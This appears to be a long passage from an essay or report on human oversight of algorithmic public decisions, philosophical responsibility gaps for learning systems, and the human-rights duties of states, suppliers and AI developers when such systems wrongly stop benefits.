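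A reviewer who makes slightly more mistakes overall could still be worth having if he stops the discriminatory ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers do this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked them to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

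Researchers gave some professionals a generic AI and others a fair one, and told them which they had. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much weight it gave to each characteristic. These professionals still followed it as often as the others followed the fair AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

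This result is less surprising given how the deciders were paid. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and in the researchers' tests the generic AI predicted performance correctly in about 91 or 92 per cent of cases, against 84.5 per cent for the fair AI. Following the generic AI was therefore a reasonable way to make money. But employers and banks give their staff much the same incentive. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

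*Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* says the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The professionals in this experiment were warned about the bias and could have picked the other applicant with one click, but many of them seem to have lacked a reason to. Oversight probably also depends on the overseer's willingness to intervene, while Article 14 is mostly about ability.

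Newer work suggests that automation bias is less of a problem among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine had used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own field found much weaker evidence or none. The survey is small, but it suggests that some of the apparent bias in older experiments came from participants' lack of effort.

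Even experts sometimes follow an AI's wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, the experts did half the images under a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall. But about 7 per cent of the time, by the researchers' measure, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

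The time limit did not make these switches more frequent. It made them worse, in that the final estimates were further from the truth, and it made the experts lean more on the AI. One common way of measuring such reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60, and settles on 50 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own. That can be a sensible way to treat a good adviser, but an overseer's job is to give the advice less weight when it is wrong.

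This small experiment tested only one task, and the AI round always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Other studies have found that time pressure sometimes makes people rely less on automation. Still, the experiment suggests that an agency could hurry its reviewers, see no rise in the number of bad approvals, and miss that each one had become more serious.

The best recent evidence in favour of oversight comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, software recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at the recommendations and then search for more people, or skip them and search by themselves. The database hid names, photographs and gender.

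Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing the rates at which qualified women and qualified men were listed. If recruiters contact 30 per cent of the qualified women and 40 per cent of the qualified men, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the software's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists.

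Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. One of the two researchers also works for Jobindex. The study tracked only whether candidates were contacted, because Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. Despite these limits, the study is a useful contrast to the Italian and German experiment, in which professionals chose between two options that a machine had already graded. The Danish recruiters did the job themselves, with the software's help. They could not see anyone's gender, had full responsibility for the list, viewed an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy, and could add people the software had missed.

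More studies of how people oversee AI in real settings would help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* says that this research is only beginning, and that most work on oversight is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If overseers often fail, a rule requiring them might seem merely useless. Green argues that it does harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word. His argument can be set out in steps:

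1. A government wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate, biased or too rigid.
2. The rules permit it as long as a person oversees the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably correct such an algorithm.
4. The rules therefore reassure the public and let the algorithm into use without fixing what was wrong with it.
5. When it harms someone, the blame falls on the official nearest the decision, and not on those who chose and built the system.

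*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the fourth step. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that improves sentencing must change some sentences. He thinks that if the court doubted the program's accuracy, it should have barred judges from using it until it improved.

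Green's fifth step uses a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators did poor work, but the chief's department had given them an unreliable tool.

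The argument depends mostly on its third step, which now looks too strong. Much of the research behind that step studied people who knew little about the task and had no stake in it, and the Danish recruiters did better. If oversight works in some settings, the conclusion should be narrower, though it would still cover a great many systems: an oversight rule gives false reassurance wherever nobody has shown that the overseers can do what the rule requires.

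The fourth step also includes the political claim that governments would have hesitated without the reassurance of a human reviewer. Green's cases make this plausible, but a survey of policy documents cannot show how often it is true, because it records what governments wrote, not what they would otherwise have done.

The point about blame applies even if oversight works. Green notes that leaders can praise an algorithm when it does well and blame the human reviewer when it does badly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warns that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). In terms of the three-part test, the danger is that the wrong person answers for a violation while the system goes on producing more violations.

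### Measures that might make it work

There are still reasons to keep people involved. A reviewer may know things that are not in the database, such as that a claimant has just lost her job. Green himself cites a study of child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Removing reviewers also would not make a bad system better. The practical problem is to find arrangements under which reviewers act like the Danish recruiters rather than the Detroit investigators.

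One proposal is that reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Green reports studies in which this improved decisions. The Danish result seems to conflict with those studies, since the fairest lists came from recruiters who saw the recommendations first. Perhaps the order matters less than whether people do some work on the case independently of the machine. The Danish recruiters ran their own searches, and HMRC's pilot staff checked payroll records, which the travel data could not have affected. A reviewer who writes down a quick guess and then reads the software's answer would technically follow the proposal but might gain little from it.

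Independent work takes time, so it is possible only if reviewers' workload is limited. The evidence for such limits is mostly indirect. Pathologists made larger errors under time pressure, and more deliberation came with fairer lists in Denmark. At an agency with 50,000 decisions a day and 50 reviewers, each reviewer would have to check 1,000 a day to cover them all. HMRC's weekly cap on new cases came with several other changes, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the cap.

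When an agency can review only a sample, its staff can decide those cases from scratch and then compare their decisions with the software's. That gives the head of the office a comparison to understand and answer for, as the tracing condition requires. The agency could also test its reviewers by slipping files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. This would make automation bias easier to prove for mistakes of fact, but would help less with questions of fairness, where people dispute the right answer.

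Reviewers also need the power to override the machine, which Article 14 gives them. The evidence suggests that this power does little by itself. The professionals in Italy and Germany had it but still followed the discriminatory AI, and they later asked for better guidance on when to override it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This could prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the machine the easiest option.

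The harsh overrides by American judges suggest that an agency might make it easier to overrule software in a person's favour than against them. A reviewer could cancel a refusal with a short note but would need a second opinion to take away something the software had granted. Mistakes would then fall more on the treasury and less on claimants. This would suit parole or child protection less well, because leniency towards one person can endanger another.

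Green would go further. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. HMRC's experience shows that the evidence would have to match the plan closely, because its pilot used different staff and a different order of checks from the full operation.

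## Whether anyone can be blamed for what a learning system does

Green complained that in Detroit, blame fell on the investigators nearest the arrest but not on the people who had chosen the software. Learning systems raise the further worry that a machine may wrong somebody without anyone deserving blame.

Suppose a city replaces its rule-based benefits program with a learning system and trains it on ten years of fraud cases. The system stops a woman's housing benefit. Months later an investigator works out that it did so because she had changed her address and her bank account in the same week, as many fraudsters had done. She had made both changes because she was leaving a violent husband. Nobody had written a rule about addresses and bank accounts, and in tests the system had made fewer mistakes than the city's clerks.

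The city can still owe her the money, because liability does not depend on blame. But what happened may be nobody's fault. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it.

### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. Whoever uses a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, because the manual describes what to expect. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Responsibility goes with control, and the maker transfers control to the user by providing the manual.

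Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. The argument runs:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The people who design and run a learning system cannot predict or control its particular outputs.
3. The machine is not a fit subject of blame.
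4. So when one of those outputs causes harm, nobody deserves the blame.

Matthias leaves the premise about the machine unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings since installation. The mistake was also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

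Matthias describes how people lose control of machines in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct any of them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch. If it keeps learning while in use, even the tests go out of date. Speed makes the problem worse, because no person can supervise in real time a machine that handles as many variables as the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, which leaves society with a gap in responsibility.

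In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons. He held that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that when a weapon chooses its own targets, neither the programmer, the commander nor the weapon itself can fairly be held responsible. Champagne (2025) writes in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that Sparrow considered this gap in responsibility serious enough to justify a ban.

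John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, added the idea of a "retribution gap" in 2016. When people suffer harm, they want a culprit punished even if no one deserves it, and they may settle on a scapegoat. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, sees a similar danger in drone swarms for disaster response, where the operator nearest the system tends to get the blame unless the organisation has specified who is accountable for what.

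### Four gaps

"Responsibility" covers several things, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

His gap is the culpability gap, in which nobody had the intention, knowledge or control that blame requires. The case of the woman leaving her husband is an example if the city and its supplier had taken all the care anyone could ask of them.

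A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. Suppose a woman's payments stop and her caseworker wants to tell her why but cannot, because the reason lies somewhere in the system's weights. No one is accusing the caseworker of a crime, but the two have lost the ordinary exchange in which one person asks why and another answers.

Under public accountability, officials owe an explanation to a court or a council. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors in several US states who could not or would not disclose why their welfare systems had made mistakes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that automation moves much of the discretion over cases from officials at the counter to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

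The active responsibility gap concerns the future. The people who design, buy or use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to do so. A procurement manager might compare bids on savings alone and sincerely believe that the effect on claimants is another department's business. HMRC came close to this when it used indicators that left out eligible families. Large bureaucracies had such gaps long before machines could learn, and HMRC's operation relied on a simple data match, which fits the claim by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that gaps can arise without a machine that learns.

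Separating the gaps matters for human rights because the three-part test requires prevention and someone to answer, but does not require blame in every case. Active responsibility serves prevention, and having someone answer is mostly a matter of public accountability. A city can meet both requirements without finding a guilty person, but not by buying one product. Software that explains each refusal would give the caseworker something to say to the woman, but it would not make the procurement manager any less indifferent.

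### What designers can foresee

Matthias concludes too quickly that people do not deserve blame for an output they could not predict. They can be blamed for knowingly risking harm even if they do not know whom they will harm. The city could not have foreseen that its system would cut off this particular woman, but tests had shown an error rate, so it could foresee that the system would wrongly cut off some people. It chose to release the system anyway.

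Matthias considers the point in a footnote and rejects it, because a statistic about lifts in general is no guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but people can be blamed for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm. In another footnote he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, and calls this "a different point". For human rights it is close to the main point, because the duty to prevent violations applies before anyone knows who the victims will be.

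One of Matthias's examples weakens his argument. He describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says that the programmer did the best he could and so cannot justly be blamed when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. That may be right, but the reason is that the programmer chose well. If he had made the opposite choice to save money on follow-up tests, he would deserve blame for the missed cancers, even though he could not have known which patients they would affect.

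Control, too, can come before the decision, as the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allows. The city's staff chose the training data, the kind of mistake they would tolerate, and what would happen after a flag. They could have kept paying the woman while somebody telephoned her. They could have fixed the system's settings after training and tested it again before each update. Matthias insists that useful machines must learn while they operate. That may be true of lifts that have to cope with a week-long conference on the 34th floor, but it is much less obvious for housing benefit, which governments have long calculated with written rules.

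An earlier choice deserves blame only if it fell short of some standard of care, and for learning systems that standard is unsettled. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare these systems to bridges. Bridges occasionally fall even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this as long as the risk, both to each person and overall, is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable but think the comparison takes for granted what has to be proved. Lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges.

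This reply seems right, but it leaves a gap that a legislature can narrow by saying what tests a system must pass and how many wrong refusals are too many. The EU's AI Act would supply part of such a standard once its postponed duties apply. Matthias himself now seems to look in this direction. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which has more to do with their power than with whether anyone can predict what a system will do.

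Champagne defends the original argument by narrowing it. He says a gap arises only with a machine that is autonomous in a sense close to free will, so that even a morally perfect company could not control what it did after release. But he also says that nobody has built such a machine yet, and a benefits system that repeats patterns from old fraud files is not one. If a machine really were that unpredictable, that would be a reason to blame whoever put it in charge of people's rent. Champagne partly accepts this when he says that any pressure on its makers must come before release.

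### Could the machine take the blame?

A few philosophers would allow the machine itself to be blamed. The usual objection is that blame works partly by making people care about consequences, and a machine that feels nothing cannot care. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think societies can set this objection aside. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns for practical reasons, and would let the community make an AI agent punishable without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

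Under maritime law, courts can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. They do this because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks ships have minds. Leibo and colleagues use this as their model for a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harmed someone, a court could seize its funds.

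That would compensate a victim, which is the purpose of liability. It is harder to see it as blame, since the agent would not understand the seizure as a reproach. The woman also does not need this remedy, because her benefits system belongs to a city with a budget and a mayor. A law that made the software the defendant would mostly help the city avoid responsibility.

### Many hands

Even if no single person had enough control to deserve all the blame, several might deserve some. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where programmers, managers, suppliers and users all affect what a system does. She worried more that each of them could blame someone else than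 that nobody would be responsible.

In the woman's case, the supplier might have used training data with few examples of people fleeing violence. The city's analyst might have looked at only the average error rate, and not at whom the errors affected. A manager might have decided to stop payments before investigating. Each fault is small, but all three were needed to leave her without rent money, so each person can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others' mistakes.

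Having more people at fault does not necessarily make each of them less to blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", with a smaller share for each wrongdoer as their number grows. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the murder. If it takes both bullets to kill him, it is harder to settle how much blame each assassin deserves, but neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other.

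So the involvement of many people makes faults hard to find, but does not by itself create a culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that public bodies now exchange far more data than they used to, so a citizen may struggle to discover which of them introduced an error. An agency can reduce this difficulty by recording who decided what. A true gap remains only if an investigator traces every decision and finds that everyone involved took proper care.

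### Whether the gap matters

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that this can happen but thinks it should not trouble anyone much. According to Champagne, Königs holds that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led a system to cause harm is plainly blameworthy, however autonomous the system. On this view, gaps in responsibility arise only when nobody acted in these ways, so they are rare and do not excuse careless people.

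Champagne answers that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. He argues that to say a gap exists is to say that something that ought to be there is missing, just as nobody can understand the word "calamity" and be indifferent to one. But this shows only that people should not use the word "gap" for a harmless absence, and Königs could use another word. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise the substantive worry, which is that the more often people can legitimately escape blame, the less reason they have to be careful. If Königs is right that people are still blamed for carelessness, though, they still have a reason to be careful, at least where investigators can find out who was careless.

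Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new machines. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that any harm an autonomous machine causes is either blameless or the indirect fault of a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real problem is machines whose risks are higher than is morally acceptable. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps. He argues that some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and that handing them to a machine may spare a person the burden of having made them.

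That last idea fits human rights law badly. An official who must choose which of two families gets the last emergency flat may well want a machine to decide, but both families can still ask why, and the official's relief does not explain the decision. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp seem to have the stronger argument about blameless harm when the damage is money that a city can repay. Their argument is less clearly right for arbitrary killing and torture, which states have a duty to punish.

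### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. He calls this relationship moral entanglement. It is similar to the position of a parent whose child has broken a neighbour's window.

Kiener gives a reason to think such a duty exists. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear what happened and that he took care. On this view, a person has to answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of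 harm.

In the case of AI, engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users all meet the test, because they all contribute to the harm and have some duty to guard against it. Kiener therefore speaks of an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. But a victim cannot question fifty people, and picking one at random would be unfair. Kiener's solution is for someone to volunteer. Others can then fairly hold that person answerable, since he or she already shared the responsibility.

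A government can write this duty into a job instead of relying on volunteers. The head of the benefits office would then know on appointment that she must meet the woman, explain what the city has learned, and say what it will change. Accepting the duty with the post removes most of the unfairness. She also needs the power to change the system, because without it she could only apologize, and she would be in the same position as the reviewer who signs.

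Kiener suggests that once such a practice is working, people will need blame only where the answers reveal a fault. This is plausible when benefits are wrongly stopped, but much less so when someone dies, since families ask for more than an explanation and treaties require more.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

So far the dispute has turned on judgement. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle part of it with a proof. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and treat the responsibility for each type of outcome as a quantity that adds up to 1. A legitimate way of sharing it out has to satisfy four axioms:

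- Attributability: a member of the group gets a share only if its actions made a difference to how likely the outcome was.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member has more than a trivial share, which rules out giving one per cent each to a hundred people.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1, so that no responsibility goes unassigned.

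The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and machines. In the medical example, a diagnostic program sends its results to a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose corrections go back to the diagnostic program. Some outcomes of such a loop depend only on its members.

Each machine also has a degree of autonomy between 0 and 1. It is the product of two numbers, one for how often the machine acts in ways that its supervisor would not have approved and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest such product among the machines in these loops, and n the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof then goes as follows:

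1. Nobody in the loop, human or machine, can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because everyone's prediction depends on what an autonomous machine will do.
2. By the foreseeability bound, no share can be larger than 1 − A.
3. The n shares together cannot be larger than n(1 − A).
4. By completeness they must add up to 1, so n(1 − A) must be at least 1.
5. That is possible only if A ≤ 1 − 1/n.

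Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold 1 − 1/n the accountability horizon. For a loop of three members it is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each member can carry at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth is left over. Nobody outside the loop can take the remainder, because attributability allows a share only to those who made a difference, and everyone inside is already at their limit. The more the machines do on their own, the less anyone can foresee and the lower each limit falls. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

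This calculation assigns shares to machines as well as people. In a loop of one person and two machines, the machines carry up to 0.6 of the 0.9. Anyone who agrees with Matthias that machines cannot bear blame has to subtract their share, which leaves the person with 0.3 and the other 0.7 unassigned. A lone human in the loop could never carry the whole amount if A were above zero. Combined with Matthias's premise, the theorem would therefore leave some responsibility unassigned in almost any such loop.

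But the impossibility result applies to fewer systems than this suggests. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three examples with invented figures. The medical system has an A of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67, and a financial trading system reaches 0.621. In the third example, officials review what AI programs draft and nothing flows back to the programs during the same decision, so there is no loop and the result does not apply, however autonomous the programs are. The leftover tenth comes from a version of the trading system with more autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga use 3,000 computer-generated groups to test whether the formulas behave as they should, not to measure any real organisation. A benefits office in which software decides and a clerk signs has no loop either, unless the software adapts to the clerk's corrections as they work.

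The foreseeability bound is also a strange rule. Suppose a man fires a gun over a crowd, with a one per cent chance of killing somebody, and somebody dies. Under the rule, he bears at most one per cent of the responsibility. The other 99 per cent is assigned to nobody, even though no AI is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace the rule to the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do, but the man could have chosen not to fire.

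In the first step of their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that members of the loop can learn little about what the machines will choose, and infer that they cannot give the outcome a high probability. In general this does not follow, because some outcomes are likely whatever the details. A city whose system wrongs several people every day can be nearly certain that it will wrong somebody tomorrow, even if the system's workings are obscure. The city's foresight of the outcome "somebody loses a benefit wrongly" is close to 1, so it can carry nearly all the responsibility for that outcome, but its foresight of "this woman loses her benefit" is tiny. The result therefore depends on how one describes the harm, which was also a problem for Matthias's argument.

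Tibebu and Shemtaga add that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem while the level of autonomy stays fixed. But in their model, a machine counts as less autonomous when it becomes easier to predict, so enough transparency could bring a group back under the threshold.

Some existing rules of legal responsibility deliberately break these axioms. Liability without fault drops the foreseeability bound. A statute can make the city pay the woman in full even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake, and the other three axioms can still hold if the city counts as a member whose actions made a difference. Under joint liability, each of several parties owes the victim the full amount, and she can collect it from whichever has the money. This breaks both the foreseeability bound and the rule that the shares add up to exactly 1, since three parties who each owe the whole have shares that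 add up to 3. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as a precedent for the collective accountability that they think highly autonomous systems will need.

The theorem shows only that responsibility can run short if it is a fixed quantity, divided among individuals and limited by what each could foresee. It does not follow that victims must go without a remedy or that nobody can be held accountable. Few people would design compensation on those assumptions, but criminal punishment comes closer to them, because courts normally require personal fault and cannot sentence one defendant for another's share. Criminal responsibility for a killing could therefore run short. A legislature could still make it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly, which would punish the earlier choice whether or not anyone foresaw the particular death.

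## Which people and institutions owe the duties

The woman whose housing benefit stopped after she changed her address and bank account in one week needs the city to restore her payments, tell her what happened and stop it happening to others. Human rights law places those duties on the state, mostly regardless of whether any person was to blame. Her rights can therefore remain protected even when there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be blamed. It is less clear how far this holds when a company causes the harm, or when the system that causes it operates from another country.

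### How a state answers for its software

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, finished its articles on state responsibility, which set out the general rules on when a state breaks international law. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The article does not mention intention or negligence. The Commission explained in its commentary that fault matters only if the particular obligation requires it, as the ban on genocide requires intent.

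The city's decision counts as the state's conduct because article 4 covers every public body, including local ones. The city itself stopped paying, so it doesn't matter whether software can be an "organ" of the state. Under article 7, a state is also responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A city whose system did something nobody told it to do is in much the same position as a government whose police officer ignored orders. If a private contractor decides claims under powers given by law, article 5 makes its conduct the state's too. That article doesn't cover a firm that only sells the program, but the city is still responsible for using it.

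There is also a breach, because moving house is not a reasonable ground in national law for withdrawing a benefit. A tribunal can establish this without finding out what happened inside the system.

A government has almost no defence in pleading that nobody could have foreseen the error. Matthias thought that a machine's unpredictability puts its makers beyond blame, but it rarely excuses a state. Article 23 excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to keep an obligation, but not if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. The city chose a learning system knowing its error rate, and it could have gone on paying her.

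The standard is different when private parties cause the harm. The UN Human Rights Committee then expects the state to take due care to prevent the harm and to investigate, punish and redress it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar position in 1988, in a case about Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student who had disappeared. The court held that a state may be responsible even when nobody has identified the person who committed the act, if the state did not take due care to prevent it or respond to it. Likewise, when an inscrutable program causes harm, the victim's claim against the state can go ahead before anyone has settled who is individually guilty.

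Whether a state has taken due care depends on what its regulator, rather than the engineer, should have foreseen. If a bank's program turns down borrowers because of their ethnicity, in a country with a good anti-discrimination law and a competent regulator, the state may have done all it owed. In that case, the borrowers have a claim only against the bank, under national law.

Enforcement is also weak. The treaty committees hear a person's complaint only if the state has accepted the procedure, and normally only after the person has tried the national courts. Their findings do not bind a government as a court judgment would. Regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa are stronger, but most people in Asia have no regional court. Most claimants are therefore protected only about as well as their own country's courts protect them.

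When a state pays compensation for a human rights violation, the money comes from taxpayers, and the manager who chose the system may never hear about it. The law of state responsibility determines which state must answer for the violation, but each government decides who within it must explain what happened.

### Five parties behind one stopped payment

The state has the final duty, but others are often better placed to prevent the harm. For example, a city's fraud detection system might be a product that one firm built from a general AI model another firm trained.

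| Party | What it can foresee | What it can change | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers (the engineers) | Where errors clustered in tests | Training data, the threshold for a flag, what they report to managers | Competent, honest work under employment law and professional codes |
| Developer of the general model | Broad weaknesses, but few particular uses | The model, its documentation, its terms of use | In the EU, technical information for firms that build on the model |
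| Company selling the fraud product | That it will wrongly flag some claimants, and often which groups | Nearly everything about the product, including whether to sell it | Due diligence under international standards; whatever national law adds |
| Buyer (the city's procurement staff) | What the contract fails to cover | Access to records, tests on local cases, the right to stop | Compliance with procurement law, on the state's behalf |
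| Public agency (the benefits office) | How claimants live and what a missed payment does to them | When payments stop, who checks first, whether to use the system | The full duties to respect, protect and fulfil, and a remedy |

The benefits office has the greatest duties but understands the software least, while human rights law hardly applies to the engineers who understand it best, as individuals, except for the gravest crimes. The engineers also lacked knowledge that benefits staff had. Any experienced caseworker could have told the supplier that people who leave violent partners tend to change their address and bank account at the same time, but nobody developing the software knew to ask.

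The contract is the natural place to bring these duties together. The city can require test results for different groups of claimants, advance notice of any change to the model, and records that a tribunal may read. Without such terms, the city may be unable to explain its own decisions, though it still has a duty to do so. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights regards public procurement as a major gap, since governments often buy systems under rules with weak human rights standards. The office recommends public registers of the systems that governments use and, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, safeguards written into contracts. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that the office has also asked states to deal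 with excessive trade-secret claims that block access to justice. A city can hardly use a secrecy clause as an excuse when it agreed to that clause.

The developer of the general model has the best argument against owing any duties, since it may not know that a benefits office uses its model. But it can foresee that some governments will use the model to judge welfare claims. It can test the model for that use, publish the results and restrict the use in its terms. Whether it must do any of this depends mostly on what duties companies have in general.

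### What companies owe

The main international standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. A company's responsibility does not depend on whether the local government meets its own duties, so a supplier cannot use weak laws in the country where it sells as an excuse.

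To show that it respects rights, a company is supposed to carry out human rights due diligence. This means continually assessing whom its activities and products might harm, acting to prevent that harm, checking whether the action worked, and telling people about it. For a fraud detection product, the company would look at who is wrongly flagged as well as how many, and would look again after each sale, since claimants differ from city to city.

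How much a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to an abuse, it should stop and help repair the damage. If its product is only "directly linked" to the abuse through a business relationship, it should use whatever influence it has on the business partner, but it need not provide the remedy itself. The United Nations Human Rights Council repeated in a 2023 resolution on new technologies that companies should try to prevent linked harm even if they have not contributed to it. In the woman's case, a supplier contributed to the harm if it knew its training data contained few people fleeing violence and sold the product without saying so. The developer of the underlying model is probably only linked, unless the supplier or others had warned it.

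Private companies that buy AI also have these duties. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights devoted a report to states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. According to ReliefWeb, the group's experts said, "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities." An employer that uses a rented program to reject applicants is still responsible for the rejections.

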